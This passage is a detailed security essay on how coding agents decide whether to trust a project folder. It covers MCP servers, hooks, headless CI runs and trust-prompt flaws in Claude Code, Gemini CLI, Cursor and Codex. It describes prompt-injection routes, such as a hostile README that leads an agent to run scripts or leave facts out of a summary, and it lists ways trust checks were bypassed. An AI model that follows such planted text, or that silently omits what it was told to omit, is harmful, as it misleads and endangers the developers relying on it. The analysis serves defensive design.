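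Asking about the server itself, as Claude Code does for servers that a project defines, comes earlier and helps more. But the person answering usually hasn't seen the tool descriptions, because the server sends them only after the harness connects. Connecting to a local server starts a program on the user's machine, which is a greater danger than the descriptions. Nothing new runs there when the server is remote, and the descriptions are the first thing a hostile server can use.

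After the user approves a server, a harness could connect to it, show the user its tool descriptions, and withhold them from the model until the user approves them too. Practical DevSecOps recommends this order. It would catch crude attacks, but few people will carefully read the descriptions of thirty tools.

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduced a program that sits between the harness and the server. It records the server's tool descriptions on first use to detect later changes, and can scan them for prompt injection. The record helps if a server turns hostile later, but the user depends on the scanner if the server was hostile from the first connection.

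### A model that can only read

One position is that a model can safely read anything as long as it has no tools, no secrets in its context and no access to an outside network. Such a model can only produce words. Day and colleagues' results support this, because the agent nearly always read the planted text but the harm still required a tool call. Day and colleagues recommend that agents get approval before they run commands or write files.

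The conditions are harder to meet than they sound. Most agents use a model on a provider's servers, so the folder's contents leave the machine even if the model can't open a connection itself. The model also needs to read files, which can contain secrets. In 2025, Lee and colleagues found that three of eight agents read files outside the workspace without asking. Most of the eight also mishandled links inside the workspace that pointed to files elsewhere. An attacker could include such a link in a folder to bring a private file into the model's context while the agent appeared to be reading only the project.

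Lee and colleagues list output rendering among the features that attackers can abuse, because a harness that loads an image or web page named in an agent's answer may contact a server the attacker chose. A safe reader would have to refuse links that lead out of the folder and show its answer as plain text.

These are ordinary programming problems, and vendors already use part of the solution. According to Anthropic (November 2026), Claude Code reads most web pages with a separate model call and passes only that call's answer to the main model. A harness could treat an untrusted folder the same way. The answer might still contain something harmful, but an attacker would have much less control over its wording than over a file's.

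### What stays in the context

The opposing view is that text the model reads early can affect it later, because the text stays in the context. Claude Code even reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md after it condenses a long conversation. If the model reads a hostile passage while it has no tools, the passage is still in the context when the user grants trust and the tools come back.

This objection is correct, but in the simplest case, reading the files before the user decides adds little risk. If the user trusts the folder, the harness will load the instruction file anyway, and the agent will probably open the README for its first task. The danger then comes mainly from having trusted a hostile folder. If the user says no and closes the session, the context disappears with it.

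Reading a project's files before the user trusts it is more dangerous when the session continues somewhere else. Claude Code lets a user move a session to another folder, so text from a stranger's project could stay in the context while the agent works on the user's own code. Claude Code also has an automatic memory, which was on by default as of June 2026. The model writes notes, which Claude Code stores in the user's home directory and loads in later sessions on the same repository. An injection in those notes would last beyond the conversation. The harness can address both problems fairly simply, by not saving notes before trust and by discarding the pre-trust context once the user has read the answer.

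### A summary requested before the decision

Suppose the developer who received birdcount asks an agent to summarise the folder to help decide whether to trust it. VS Code and Snowflake's editor view don't allow this in an untrusted folder. In August 2026, IBM instead advised people to start Bob in untrusted mode and use that session to understand unfamiliar code. In this mode, Bob ignores AGENTS.md and requires approval before running any tool. But the README, where Day and colleagues planted their text, is still available.

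The first position holds up well for the developer's machine. If a passage in the README leads the model to request a script, Bob has to ask first. Refusing outright would be safer because, as Trail of Bits observed, people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know well, which makes them poor judges of the commands it proposes. Someone asking what a folder contains is clearly in that situation, and a summary doesn't need scripts anyway.

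The position fails for the summary, because the developer is going to act on it and the text in the folder can affect what the model writes. A hostile README could contain instructions to leave out the start-up hook, or to describe the MCP server as a routine component. This needs no tools, secrets or network, and discarding the context afterwards doesn't help, because by then the developer has read the summary. The second position is right here, although the problem doesn't depend on the model remembering anything.

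If a model will run a script because a README tells it to, it will presumably also leave a sentence out of what it tells the user when a README asks for that. The user is less likely to notice the omission than a command. Neither experiment measured omissions. Day and colleagues counted scripts that ran, and Zhu and colleagues counted secrets that leaked.

A summary can still be useful if it contains a warning. The warnings in Zhu and colleagues' runs often came too late, but an agent that can't run anything gives its warning while the developer can still say no. An attacker also has little reason to plant a false warning. A reassuring summary deserves much less weight, because an attacker would want the model to write one.

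Ordinary code can collect the facts that matter most for the decision, without a model. Claude Code's trust prompt gets its list of permissions from the project's settings this way, so no wording in a README can make it skip an entry. A harness could show such a list of hooks, servers and permissions above the model's summary, clearly separated from it, and display the instruction file as plain text. The developer could then read birdcount's request for short functions and British bird names before any model received it as an instruction.

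## How Gemini CLI treats automated runs with nobody to ask

Google's Gemini CLI compiles such a list before it shows its trust prompt. It also runs on build machines in headless mode, where nobody is present to read the list or answer the prompt. Until April 2026, it automatically trusted the folder in that mode.

### The list that comes before the question

According to Google's documentation as of August 2026, Gemini CLI begins with a discovery phase. It scans the folder and shows the user which custom commands, MCP servers, hooks and skills it found, along with any project settings that would override the user's own. It also flags settings that approve tools automatically or switch off the sandbox. The user can then trust the folder, trust its parent folder, or decline.

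Discovery happens before the user has decided whether to trust the folder, and it reads files that an attacker may have written. To list a hook, the harness has to open the settings file, decode it and find the command without running it. It can show an MCP server's name but not its tool descriptions, because getting those would require starting the server. It also has to compare the project's settings with the user's without letting the project's values take effect.

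The code that reads these files could have a bug, and the list also displays names that a stranger chose. The names could contain control characters that change how the prompt looks, so the harness should remove those characters and print the names as plain text.

If discovery fails on a file, for example because the settings are malformed, Gemini CLI displays the error prominently. This is sensible, because otherwise an attacker could try to write a file that the scanner rejects and skips but that Gemini CLI accepts once the user has trusted the folder.

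If birdcount's files were written for Gemini CLI, the list would include the hook that prints the date and the program that looks up species. Going by Google's categories, it would not include the Git configuration or the two libraries. The categories also don't include environment files, unless Google counts them as setting overrides. These files set environment variables and are important in headless mode.

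### Safe mode

If the user declines, Gemini CLI continues in what Google calls safe mode. It ignores the project's settings and environment files, doesn't connect to MCP servers, and asks before it runs any tool, even if the user normally approves tools automatically. The user can't install, update or remove extensions.

Safe mode also drops custom commands, including those the user wrote for all projects. That seems stricter than necessary, because those commands come from the home directory, which the attacker doesn't control. Bob has a nearly identical safe mode but keeps the user's own modes and skills, according to IBM.

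Both tools let people ask the model about an untrusted folder, whereas Visual Studio Code's restricted mode doesn't let agents run at all. But safe mode needs a person to answer its prompts about tools, and nobody is there to do that on a build machine.

### Whether the check is on by default

The August page describes the whole feature as disabled by default. If that is correct, people who have never changed the setting get no list, no trust prompt and no safe mode. However, a July 2026 copy of Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* lists the setting as on by default.

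The July copy is probably right, even though it is older. When Google changed headless mode in April, it warned that the change affected every workflow using its Gemini CLI action for GitHub. A check that was off by default is unlikely to have disrupted workflows whose owners had never turned it on. Google could have switched the default back between July and August, but that would have undone most of its fix, since a headless run stops in an untrusted folder only if the feature is on. It is more likely that the explanatory page is out of date. Users can check the current value in Gemini CLI's settings dialog.

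### A stranger's contribution on a build machine

Some projects have an agent review proposed changes automatically. When a contributor sends a pull request, a build service such as GitHub Actions copies the changed project to a temporary machine and starts the agent there. The workspace contains the contributor's version of the files, which may include the agent's configuration.

Before version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the workspace in headless mode and loaded its configuration and environment variables. In an advisory of 24 April 2026, published in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Google warned that hostile variables in the project's Gemini folder could lead to code running on the build machine. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-12537.

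The advisory doesn't identify the variables involved. In general, environment variables can change how Gemini CLI works, including which model it uses and where it sends its requests, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* (August 2026). Gemini CLI filters a few debugging variables out of a project's general environment file but filters nothing out of the one in its own configuration folder.

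The flaw has the maximum severity score, 10.0, based on the assumptions that an attacker can work over the network, needs no account on the target and doesn't need a victim to do anything. Similar assumptions made the 9.8 for a Codex flaw misleading, because somebody had to open a prepared folder. They fit better here, because when a workflow starts on every pull request, the build service processes a contributor's change automatically. The score still describes the worst case. The flaw affected only headless runs, and a stranger can't exploit it through a workflow that handles only the maintainers' own changes.

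The same advisory covers a second flaw, which affected what the model could do once a run had started. Operators, the people who set up automated runs, could list the commands the agent was allowed to run. In its most permissive mode, Gemini CLI ignored the details of that list, so allowing one harmless command let the agent run any command. A prompt injection in a bug report could have exploited this. Version 0.39.1 applies the list in that mode too.

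Google fixed the first flaw by requiring explicit trust before Gemini CLI processes the project's configuration. According to OSV's copy of the advisory in April, automated runs would fail to load their project settings until the runs were updated. The August documentation is stricter, and a run in an untrusted folder stops with an error. Google may have tightened the rule in between, or the advisory may have been loosely worded.

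Operators can declare trust in advance with a start-up option or an environment variable that applies to a single session. The advisory and the later documentation spell the variable's name differently, so copying it from the current documentation is safer.

Google's GitHub action fetches the latest Gemini CLI by default, so many workflows received the fix without anyone changing them. SC Media's *Google* reports that the company warned organisations they might have to take further steps to keep their builds working. Pinning a version protects against a hostile update, but it also blocks security fixes, so workflows pinned to an older version kept running with the flaw until someone updated them.

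Gemini CLI's treatment of automated runs still matters, even though Google has withdrawn the tool from consumers. *Gemini CLI 遷移* (conniewang, 2026) explains that companies with enterprise licences and developers with paid API keys can still use it, and these are the likely users of automated runs. Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*, with facts checked in October 2026, covers version 0.64.0 and describes weekly releases.

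### Declaring trust in a stranger's files

According to Google's instructions for GitHub workflows, as copied in *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance*, the operator can declare the workspace trusted if a workflow handles only material from trusted collaborators. If it handles pull requests or bug reports from outsiders, the operator should first make the workflow safer, then declare the workspace trusted.

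The recommended precautions are to give the build's access tokens as few permissions as possible, to limit the agent to a few tools for listing, reading and searching files, and to have a maintainer start each review by hand. Google warns that even a token with reduced permissions can be dangerous.

The declaration covers the whole workspace. If the workspace is the contributor's version of the project, the declaration appears to let in the same settings and environment files that the fix was meant to keep out. A short list of tools restricts what the model can request, but not what the harness does with configuration at start-up. Weak tokens limit the damage, and a maintainer who starts the review by hand can check the configuration files first, if they know which ones matter. An operator who follows this advice is accepting a risk, which is different from trusting the contributor.

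It would be safer to start the agent in the maintainers' version of the project and give it the contribution as text. Anthropic's documentation from September 2026 includes an example script that could be used this way. It fetches the changes in a pull request and passes them to Claude Code for a security review. If the script runs in a copy of the main branch, the settings, hooks and MCP servers come from the maintainers.

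With this approach, the changes can still contain a prompt injection that might influence the review, and the agent can't run the tests on the changed code. It sees the edited lines but not the rest of the contributor's files, although it can read the maintainers' versions. That is probably enough for many reviews.

### Claude Code's rule for headless runs

According to Anthropic's security page in June 2026, trust verification was disabled in headless runs, except those using a separate worktree, which required someone to have trusted the folder earlier. By 24 November, that note was gone, and the page described the trust dialog only for interactive sessions. The details are now on other pages. The new wording doesn't show whether Claude Code's behaviour also changed.

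The current rule varies across parts of a project. According to Anthropic's September documentation, a headless run normally executes the project's hooks and connects to its MCP servers, even in a folder nobody has ever trusted. It skips both the trust dialog and each server's approval prompt.

The documentation from the end of October adds that Claude Code treats a headless run as trusted when deciding whether it may run Git to check who supplied the local settings file. But rules in the shared project settings that allow actions or give access to more directories still don't take effect until someone has trusted that specific project, even if they have already trusted a parent folder. Claude Code prints a warning about the rules it skips, so an operator can find out why an action didn't go ahead.

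Claude Code has a stricter rule for background sessions, which continue without occupying the terminal. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command exits with an error if the folder is untrusted and no dialog can appear. In another kind of unattended run, Claude Code executes an untrusted folder's hooks.

In ordinary headless runs, Claude Code oddly runs hooks but doesn't apply rules that allow actions, even though a hook runs a command directly and a rule matters only if the model requests the action. Headless runs also start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any request that would need approval unless the operator has arranged for a program to answer. A contributor can avoid these checks by adding a hook to the project settings instead of planting an instruction in a README.

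MCP servers have the same problem. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how a server defined by a project can start with the user's full privileges after one click on the trust dialog. In a headless run, the server can start without that click.

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's choice. Developers run many headless scripts in their own projects and expect the same hooks and servers as in an interactive session. Some of those hooks prevent dangerous edits. Stopping every such script to ask about trust would break a lot of working automation to guard against outsiders who have no part in these projects.

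Anthropic tells people to decide what a repository they didn't write may run before they start a headless session in it. Turning hooks off in personal settings, for example, isn't enough, because the project's settings take precedence and can turn them back on. The operator has to turn them off for the specific run.

Anthropic recommends that scripts use the leaner start-up mode described earlier, and it plans to make that mode the default for headless runs. That would be a substantial improvement, but the mode still accepts the project's environment variables, the kind of configuration that Gemini CLI now holds back in an untrusted folder. The option to read only the user's own settings is still safer when the agent runs on a stranger's contribution.

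### Choosing a default when nobody can answer

| When the operator has said nothing | What happens to a build with an outside contribution | Where this applied |
|---|---|---|
| Assume trust | The contributor's configuration takes effect on the build machine | Gemini CLI before 0.39.1; Claude Code for project hooks and MCP servers (September 2026) |
| Refuse | The run stops before the agent does any work | Gemini CLI (August 2026); Claude Code's background sessions (October 2026) |
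| Continue restricted | The agent works without some or all of the contributor's configuration | Claude Code for project rules that allow actions (October 2026) |

Codex's general rule for untrusted projects, which OpenAI's *Config basics* (May 2026) also sets out, resembles continuing restricted.

Assuming trust is convenient and may be fine in a private repository where everyone who can propose a change is a colleague. In a public project, it lets anyone with an account propose configuration that the build will apply. Many builds already execute contributors' code by running their tests, but a test job can often run without secrets. A job with an agent usually holds a key for the model, and often a token for posting the review, so the same code can do more harm there.

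Refusing protects these secrets, and the maintainers notice immediately because the build fails. The quickest fix is to declare trust in the workflow, which is dangerous because it restores the old behaviour for every later contribution. A person who clicks "yes" to get rid of a dialog has at least seen which folder it is about, but maintainers who declare trust in a workflow are approving pull requests that nobody has written yet.

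A restricted run avoids much of that pressure because it can still produce a review. It would have to deny tools that need approval, since Gemini CLI asks each time and nobody is there to answer. Reading and searching files would be enough for most reviews.

Its weakness is that nobody may notice when something is missing. If a review depends on a team's MCP server to look up known bugs, the agent could skip the lookup and still report that the change looks fine. The harness should therefore list the configuration it ignored in the build's log, and stop with an error if the operator asked for a feature that needs it.

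A restricted run may also lose the project's protective rules, but the contributor could have deleted those from their own version anyway. Protections against outsiders have to come from somewhere outsiders can't edit, such as the operator's settings or the permissions of the build's tokens.

The operator can decide in advance under any of these defaults, but the harness still needs a rule for operators who haven't decided. A single switch that trusts the workspace also covers whatever the next contributor puts there. It is better for the operator to supply specific settings and MCP servers from outside the workspace, so that the build uses the same configuration whoever sent the change.

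For builds that handle outside contributions, the best default seems to be to continue in a restricted mode with the operator's configuration. This keeps the contributor's settings out and gives maintainers little reason to turn the protection off. A harness that can't yet read a project without applying its configuration should refuse to run.

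## What a yes to the trust prompt covers, and for how long

Anthropic, Anysphere and Google have all fixed flaws by making an agent wait until someone has trusted the workspace. The wait helps only if people know what they are agreeing to. How long their approval lasts also matters, because a folder can change a great deal afterward.

### Hooks that ran after the user agreed

In Check Point's first finding about Claude Code, from July 2025, nothing ran before the user accepted the trust prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu wrote a harmless hook that opened the calculator when a session began. According to the trust prompt, Claude Code might read files and, "with your permission", execute them. Claude Code asked before it ran ordinary shell commands, so they expected it to ask about the hook too. They accepted the prompt, and the calculator opened immediately.

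The phrase could mean that accepting the prompt gives permission, or that Claude Code will ask again later. Anyone who had used the program for a while would expect it to ask again. The hook ran only after the user answered the prompt, so Anthropic didn't have to correct the order of the two. Instead, it wrote a fuller warning, which it finished on 26 August 2025 after several rounds with the researchers.

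Some later accounts wrongly say these hooks ran before the prompt. The mistake is easy to make because Check Point published the finding together with two flaws that did take effect early, including the MCP server flaw, CVE-2025-59536. Sonar also found a different hook that ran before the prompt.

### Four prompts for the same permission

In May 2026 Adversa AI published TrustFall, a comparison of four command-line agents. All four could start MCP servers defined by the workspace, with all the user's permissions, as soon as the user trusted the folder. Each prompt had "yes" as the default answer, so the user could accept by pressing Enter.

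| Agent, May 2026 | What the trust prompt disclosed about MCP servers | Answer selected in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nothing | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Nothing | Yes |
| Cursor's command-line agent | A general warning, without a list | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | A warning and the name of each server | Trust |

Claude Code's trust prompt used to disclose more. Before version 2.1, according to Adversa AI, it warned that the project's MCP definitions could run code, and people could trust the folder while leaving the MCP servers off. The newer prompt asked whether they had created the project or trusted it, and said Claude Code could read, edit and execute files "here". "Here" is misleading, because an MCP server can also read the user's keys and other projects. By late 2026 the prompt listed the permissions and extra directories a project would grant, which answers part of the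 complaint.

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. In Adversa AI's paraphrase, Anthropic regards the trust prompt as the security boundary for the project's configuration, so a user who accepts the prompt consents to all of that configuration. On that view, a server crosses the boundary only if it starts before the user answers.

Adversa AI objects that users aren't told what they accept, though it doesn't dispute where Anthropic drew the boundary. Someone can trust the code in a folder, in the sense of believing that a decent person wrote it, without expecting a program to start as soon as they press Enter.

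The report also compares MCP servers with Claude Code's most permissive mode. When a project tried to select that mode, people saw a second warning in red, with refusal selected by default. Yet in that mode the model still has to request something harmful, whereas a hostile server can do harm as soon as it starts. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them. This may well be how the difference arose, but it doesn't explain why the more direct danger should get the weaker warning.

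Anthropic could keep its boundary and still meet most of the objection, but it would have to tell users in the prompt that programs from the folder will start at once and can reach files outside it. Neither side seems to have tested what users understand by the current wording, though this would be fairly easy to do.

Claude Code asks for separate approval of a project's MCP servers, but a repository can contain approvals for its own servers. As of November 2026, Anthropic states that Claude Code ignores those approvals until the user trusts the folder, which suggests that it honors them afterwards. If so, a hostile project can avoid the server prompt, and the user's only decision is whether to trust the folder.

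A list of servers and hooks, like the one Gemini CLI shows, would be better than a general question, but it can't be complete. Datadog Security Labs found that a setting in a trusted project could make Claude Code's own Git query start a program stored in the repository. The project declared no hooks or servers, so a reader of such a list would have seen nothing odd. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, and a prompt could include that advice in one sentence above the list.

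### How carefully people answer

Better wording helps only if people read it, and the evidence from older software is mixed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a website's security certificate, the figures were a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Most people can evidently heed a warning, but the share who do varies a lot between warnings.

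App permissions did worse. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installing it. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of survey respondents answered all three questions about the permissions correctly. A longer trust prompt may not solve the problem, because Android users could already read what an app could do.

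For coding agents, the best figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of permission prompts, each of which covers a single action. That proves little alone, since most of the actions were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

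The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing human approval with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But a more careful group would have to do several times better before the prompts offered much protection.

People see a trust prompt once per folder, rather than fifty times in an afternoon as with these prompts, so the 17% from the start of a session is probably the closer comparison. Still, a tester who sees a dangerous command has something specific to object to, which a person asked about a whole folder usually doesn't. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may read plans more closely because a plan concerns the work they asked for, or they may dislike many of the plans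 for reasons unrelated to security.

These figures make the preselected answer important, because some people will press Enter out of habit. A vendor that preselects yes has made the decision for them. If Enter instead opened the folder in a restricted mode where the agent could still read and explain the code, a careless answer would do the user little harm.

A prompt must also come before the action it asks about. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, reports that the coding assistant Windsurf wrote changes to disk before its "Accept" and "Reject" buttons appeared, so clicking "Reject" could only undo a change that had already been made.

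### Where the agent keeps the answer

As of November 2026, Claude Code saves the user's trust for each directory and doesn't ask again there, according to Anthropic. The exception is the home directory, where trust lasts for one session and no setting can make it permanent. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but permanent trust in the home directory could cover almost everything a person ever downloads.

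According to GitHub, a plain "Yes" in Copilot CLI lasts for the current session, and a second option remembers the folder for future sessions. Pressing Enter therefore grants less than it does in Claude Code. Both answers also cover every folder below the current one. Copilot CLI keeps the remembered folders in a list in the user's home directory, where the user can remove them. GitHub advises remembering a location only if it will always be safe, which is hard to be sure of when other people can change the repository.

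The record has to be somewhere the author of the workspace can't write. Claude Code's local settings file, which can hold a person's approvals of MCP servers, doesn't meet that requirement because it is inside the project. Before version 2.1.207, according to Anthropic, Claude Code applied those approvals even in a folder the user had never trusted, as long as Git didn't track the file. The sender of birdcount could have put such a file in the archive, and its approvals would have looked like the developer's own earlier decision. Claude Code now waits for the trust prompt before it applies them.

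The harness also has to look up the right record. OSV's *Claude Code arbitrary code execution via git worktree commondir trust dialog bypass* (2026) describes CVE-2026-40068, a case in which it didn't. Each Git worktree contains a file that gives the location of the Git data it shares with the project's other worktrees. Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used this file, without checking its contents, to decide whether the user had already trusted a folder, presumably so that a new worktree of a trusted project wouldn't cause another prompt.

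A hostile repository could therefore point to a path that the victim had already trusted, and Claude Code would skip the prompt and run the repository's hooks immediately. The attacker had to know or guess such a path, which made the attack harder, but many people keep their projects in predictable places. As with the permission mode in CVE-2026-33068, making hooks wait for the prompt didn't help because the prompt never appeared. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

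### A path, a name or exact contents

The simplest way for the harness to save an answer is to record the folder's path. The path identifies where the folder is, but not what it contains today. The harness can instead record approval for a particular server or hook, which is more specific but can fail in a different way.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, described a flaw in Cursor that they called MCPoison. Cursor asked for approval before it first used a project's MCP server, then stored the approval under the server's name. Anyone who could change the shared repository could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and later replace it with a different program under the same name. Cursor then ran the new program without asking, and ran it again each time the colleague opened the project.

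Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention it, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now brought a new prompt. A harness that compares exact text will sometimes prompt users about changes that don't matter, but its developers don't have to write code to identify dangerous changes, so attackers have no such code to search for mistakes.

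Codex treats hooks similarly. According to Datadog Security Labs, it has hashed each hook's definition since version 0.129.0 and skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Hooks that an organisation manages centrally are exempt. According to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, Gemini CLI treats a project hook as new and untrusted if its name or command changes, and warns the user before running it.

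These checks cover only the hook's definition. If a hook runs a script elsewhere in the repository, someone can change the script without changing the definition, and Codex won't ask again. So if all of a project's hooks call scripts, the checks give little protection against someone who can edit both the definitions and the scripts.

direnv, a small tool that sets environment variables when someone enters a folder in a terminal, takes the same idea further. Its approval applies to the exact contents of a whole file. After any edit, direnv refuses to load the file until the user approves it again.

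| What the yes refers to | Example | Later change that causes no new question |
|---|---|---|
| One folder's path | Claude Code's saved trust (November 2026) | New or altered project settings |
| A folder and everything below it | Copilot CLI's remembered folders (November 2026) | The same, and whole new projects inside the folder |
| A server's name | Cursor before version 1.3 | A different program under the old name |
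| The text of a definition | Cursor's MCP servers since version 1.3; Codex's hooks (August 2026) | A rewritten script that the definition starts |
| The contents of one file | direnv | Edits to other files that it uses |

The same agent can appear in different rows for different features. Codex reviews each hook separately, but Datadog Security Labs found that version 0.143.0 required only folder trust to start a project's MCP server. An attacker can therefore avoid the hook review by defining a server instead.

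### An outsider's update to a trusted repository

Suppose the developer has checked birdcount, trusted it and become one of its maintainers. A year later, a stranger sends a pull request that fixes a counting bug but also changes the program behind the species server. To look at the fix, the developer switches to the stranger's branch and starts an agent.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes nearly this situation. The tester trusted a repository, switched to a branch that defined a new MCP server, and opened Claude Code. The server's program ran before the tester asked for anything, even if nobody had logged in to Claude Code.

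Anthropic replied that this was working as designed. According to the reply, which Immersive Labs quotes, trusting a folder covers the repository's configuration and whatever the user later checks out into it, "including other branches". The prompt's threat model excludes malicious changes to a repository the user already trusts.

OpenAI and Google have taken the same view. Mindgard, a security company, reported the problem in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in February 2026, according to its *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Once a user had trusted a folder, each agent applied later changes to the folder's project configuration without asking again. All three vendors closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability.

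The vendors' position is reasonable when the update comes from a colleague. The developer will probably run the new code soon anyway, so asking about the settings would guard only one of the routes an attacker could use.

Anthropic also told Mindgard that users should rely on ordinary safeguards such as pull requests and code review. That works for changes that somebody has reviewed and merged, but not for the maintainer of birdcount, who opened the stranger's branch to review it. As Mindgard points out, a reviewer can also miss the change if it is one word in a pull request of forty files.

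The comparison with Visual Studio Code is only partly right. Anthropic told Immersive Labs that VS Code's Workspace Trust doesn't ask again after someone checks out another branch. But VS Code has a stricter rule for MCP servers, the feature Immersive Labs tested. According to Microsoft's documentation, which Mindgard quotes, people must confirm their trust in a server again when its configuration changes.

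OpenAI made a stronger objection, arguing that asking after every change would tire people out and that several developer tools might all ask about the same update. Anthropic's experiment supports the first part, because the more prompts testers had seen, the fewer dangerous commands they refused. Mindgard answers that project configuration rarely changes, so most people would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. This is plausible, but Mindgard gives no counts. Anyone could check by counting how often these files change in public repositories.

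Mindgard and Immersive Labs propose much the same remedy. When the user trusts a folder, the harness would store hashes of the files that can start programs. At each later start it would check the files against those hashes and, if something had changed, show the user the change and ask again. In birdcount the maintainer would see that the species server now starts a different program, which is odd for a fix to a counting bug. The maintainer would have only a few lines to review, few enough to actually read, unlike at the original trust prompt.

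A maintainer may switch between branches many times a day, so the harness should remember every configuration they have approved and not ask again when they return to one. If the user says no, Immersive Labs' design would leave the whole folder untrusted, whereas Mindgard's would block only the configuration in question. Mindgard's design seems better for reviewing, because the maintainer can keep the team's usual tools while reading the stranger's fix.

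Mindgard would also show who committed the change. That could mislead people, because Git lets anyone put any name on a commit, and an attacker would choose a familiar one.

Mindgard wants the hashes to include scripts that a hook refers to. This would close the gap in Codex's check, but deciding which files to include is difficult. A hook that runs the project's tests depends on most of the repository, and users would find it intolerable to be asked again after every code edit. A sensible limit might be to hash the definitions and any script they name directly. An attacker could still hide something deeper in the code, but could no longer add a new server or hook unnoticed.

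Until agents ask again, a maintainer can get a similar result by keeping outsiders' branches out of the trusted folder. A fresh clone in a separate folder has its own path, so the agent should show its trust prompt there unless the user has already trusted a folder above it.

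## How office software, removable drives and text editors ask first

Operating systems, office programs and text editors have opened files from strangers for decades, and several used to run code from those files without asking. Published figures exist for two of these cases, Windows AutoRun and Office macros, from around the time Microsoft made the software ask first.

### AutoRun on removable drives

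AutoRun started a program from a disc or drive as soon as someone connected it. This let a software CD open its own installer, but it also helped worms spread. An infected computer copied the worm to every USB stick plugged into it, and the next computer ran the worm from the stick. Some versions of Windows showed a menu first, but the drive could add its own entries. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011) describes malware that added a second "Open folder to view files" entry, which installed the malware when someone chose it.

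In April 2009 Microsoft announced that Windows 7 would restrict AutoRun so that programs on USB sticks would no longer start by themselves, though those on CDs and DVDs still could. Microsoft's *Autorun* page gives the Conficker worm as a reason. Later that year Microsoft offered the same change for older versions of Windows as a download, and on 8 February 2011 it began delivering the change through Windows Update.

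*Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* (Shostack, 2011) explains that Microsoft labelled the update "non-security" because AutoRun worked as designed, so the company didn't consider it a vulnerability. Anthropic gave much the same reason for not asking again when a trusted folder's configuration changes. Microsoft changed the default anyway because so much malware was using AutoRun.

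The number of infections then fell quickly. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011 the company's removal tool was finding 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on Windows XP than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Vista. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the update than in the three months before. It also reports a drop from about 1.8 million in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011, but some of that drop had other causes, because infections peaked in June 2010, eight months before the update.

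The figures count malware from families known to use AutoRun, however it reached each computer, so Shostack avoided the phrase "infected because of AutoRun". Conficker also spread through network drives, guessed passwords and an old Windows flaw. Faulhaber and colleagues couldn't tell these routes apart, so they assigned a quarter of Conficker infections to each. Microsoft's tool also removes the malware it counts, which would have reduced the numbers somewhat even without the update.

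The update probably still caused most of the decline, because infections fell almost immediately on the two systems that received it, XP and Vista. Attempted infections fell too, though less steeply, as expected if fewer infected computers were writing to USB sticks. Windows 7 would make a good comparison, since it had the new default from the start. If infections stayed level there while falling on XP and Vista, the update was almost certainly the cause. It did not eliminate this kind of malware, since IT Business Edge's *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* describes a surge after Windows 8 came out.

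Most users lost very little when Windows stopped starting programs from USB sticks automatically, because they could still open the stick and start a program themselves. Device makers lost more, and some adopted U3, a design that makes part of a USB stick appear to Windows as a CD so that its software could still start automatically. An attacker could in principle do the same. Microsoft published a tool for restoring the old behaviour, and told The Register that it had waited for the industry to agree before pushing the update to everyone.

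### Reading a document without trusting it

Office documents can contain macros, small programs that automate tasks, and can exploit bugs in the code that opens them. Outlook used to ask people about an attachment's source each time they opened one. *Protected View in Office 2010*, by a Microsoft security manager, describes this question as extremely hard to answer without seeing the contents. Office 2010 dropped the question and opened attachments read-only, in Protected View. Microsoft had addressed this problem in Office eleven years before VS Code began asking people about folders they hadn't yet seen.

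In Protected View, Word runs as two processes. One has the user's normal rights and draws the window, the menus and the "Enable Editing" button. The other opens the document in a sandbox with very few rights and has to go through the first process to reach the user's files. Windows prevents the sandboxed process from sending clicks to the first, so a hostile document can't press the button.

Microsoft's *Plan Protected View settings for Office 2010* says that macros, add-ins, database connections and links did not work in that version's Protected View. Microsoft's *What is Protected View?*, which covers current versions, says that add-ins may run. Word doesn't download a font the document needs until the user enables editing, so the text may appear in the wrong font or as black boxes. People have to leave Protected View to edit or print.

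This hardly matters for many documents. Microsoft's *Security overview for Office 2010* notes that people can read a document and close it without making any security decision, and that reading is often all they wanted to do. Microsoft defends Protected View by explaining its design, though, and these explanations include no infection figures to compare with AutoRun's.

### Where the internet mark gets lost

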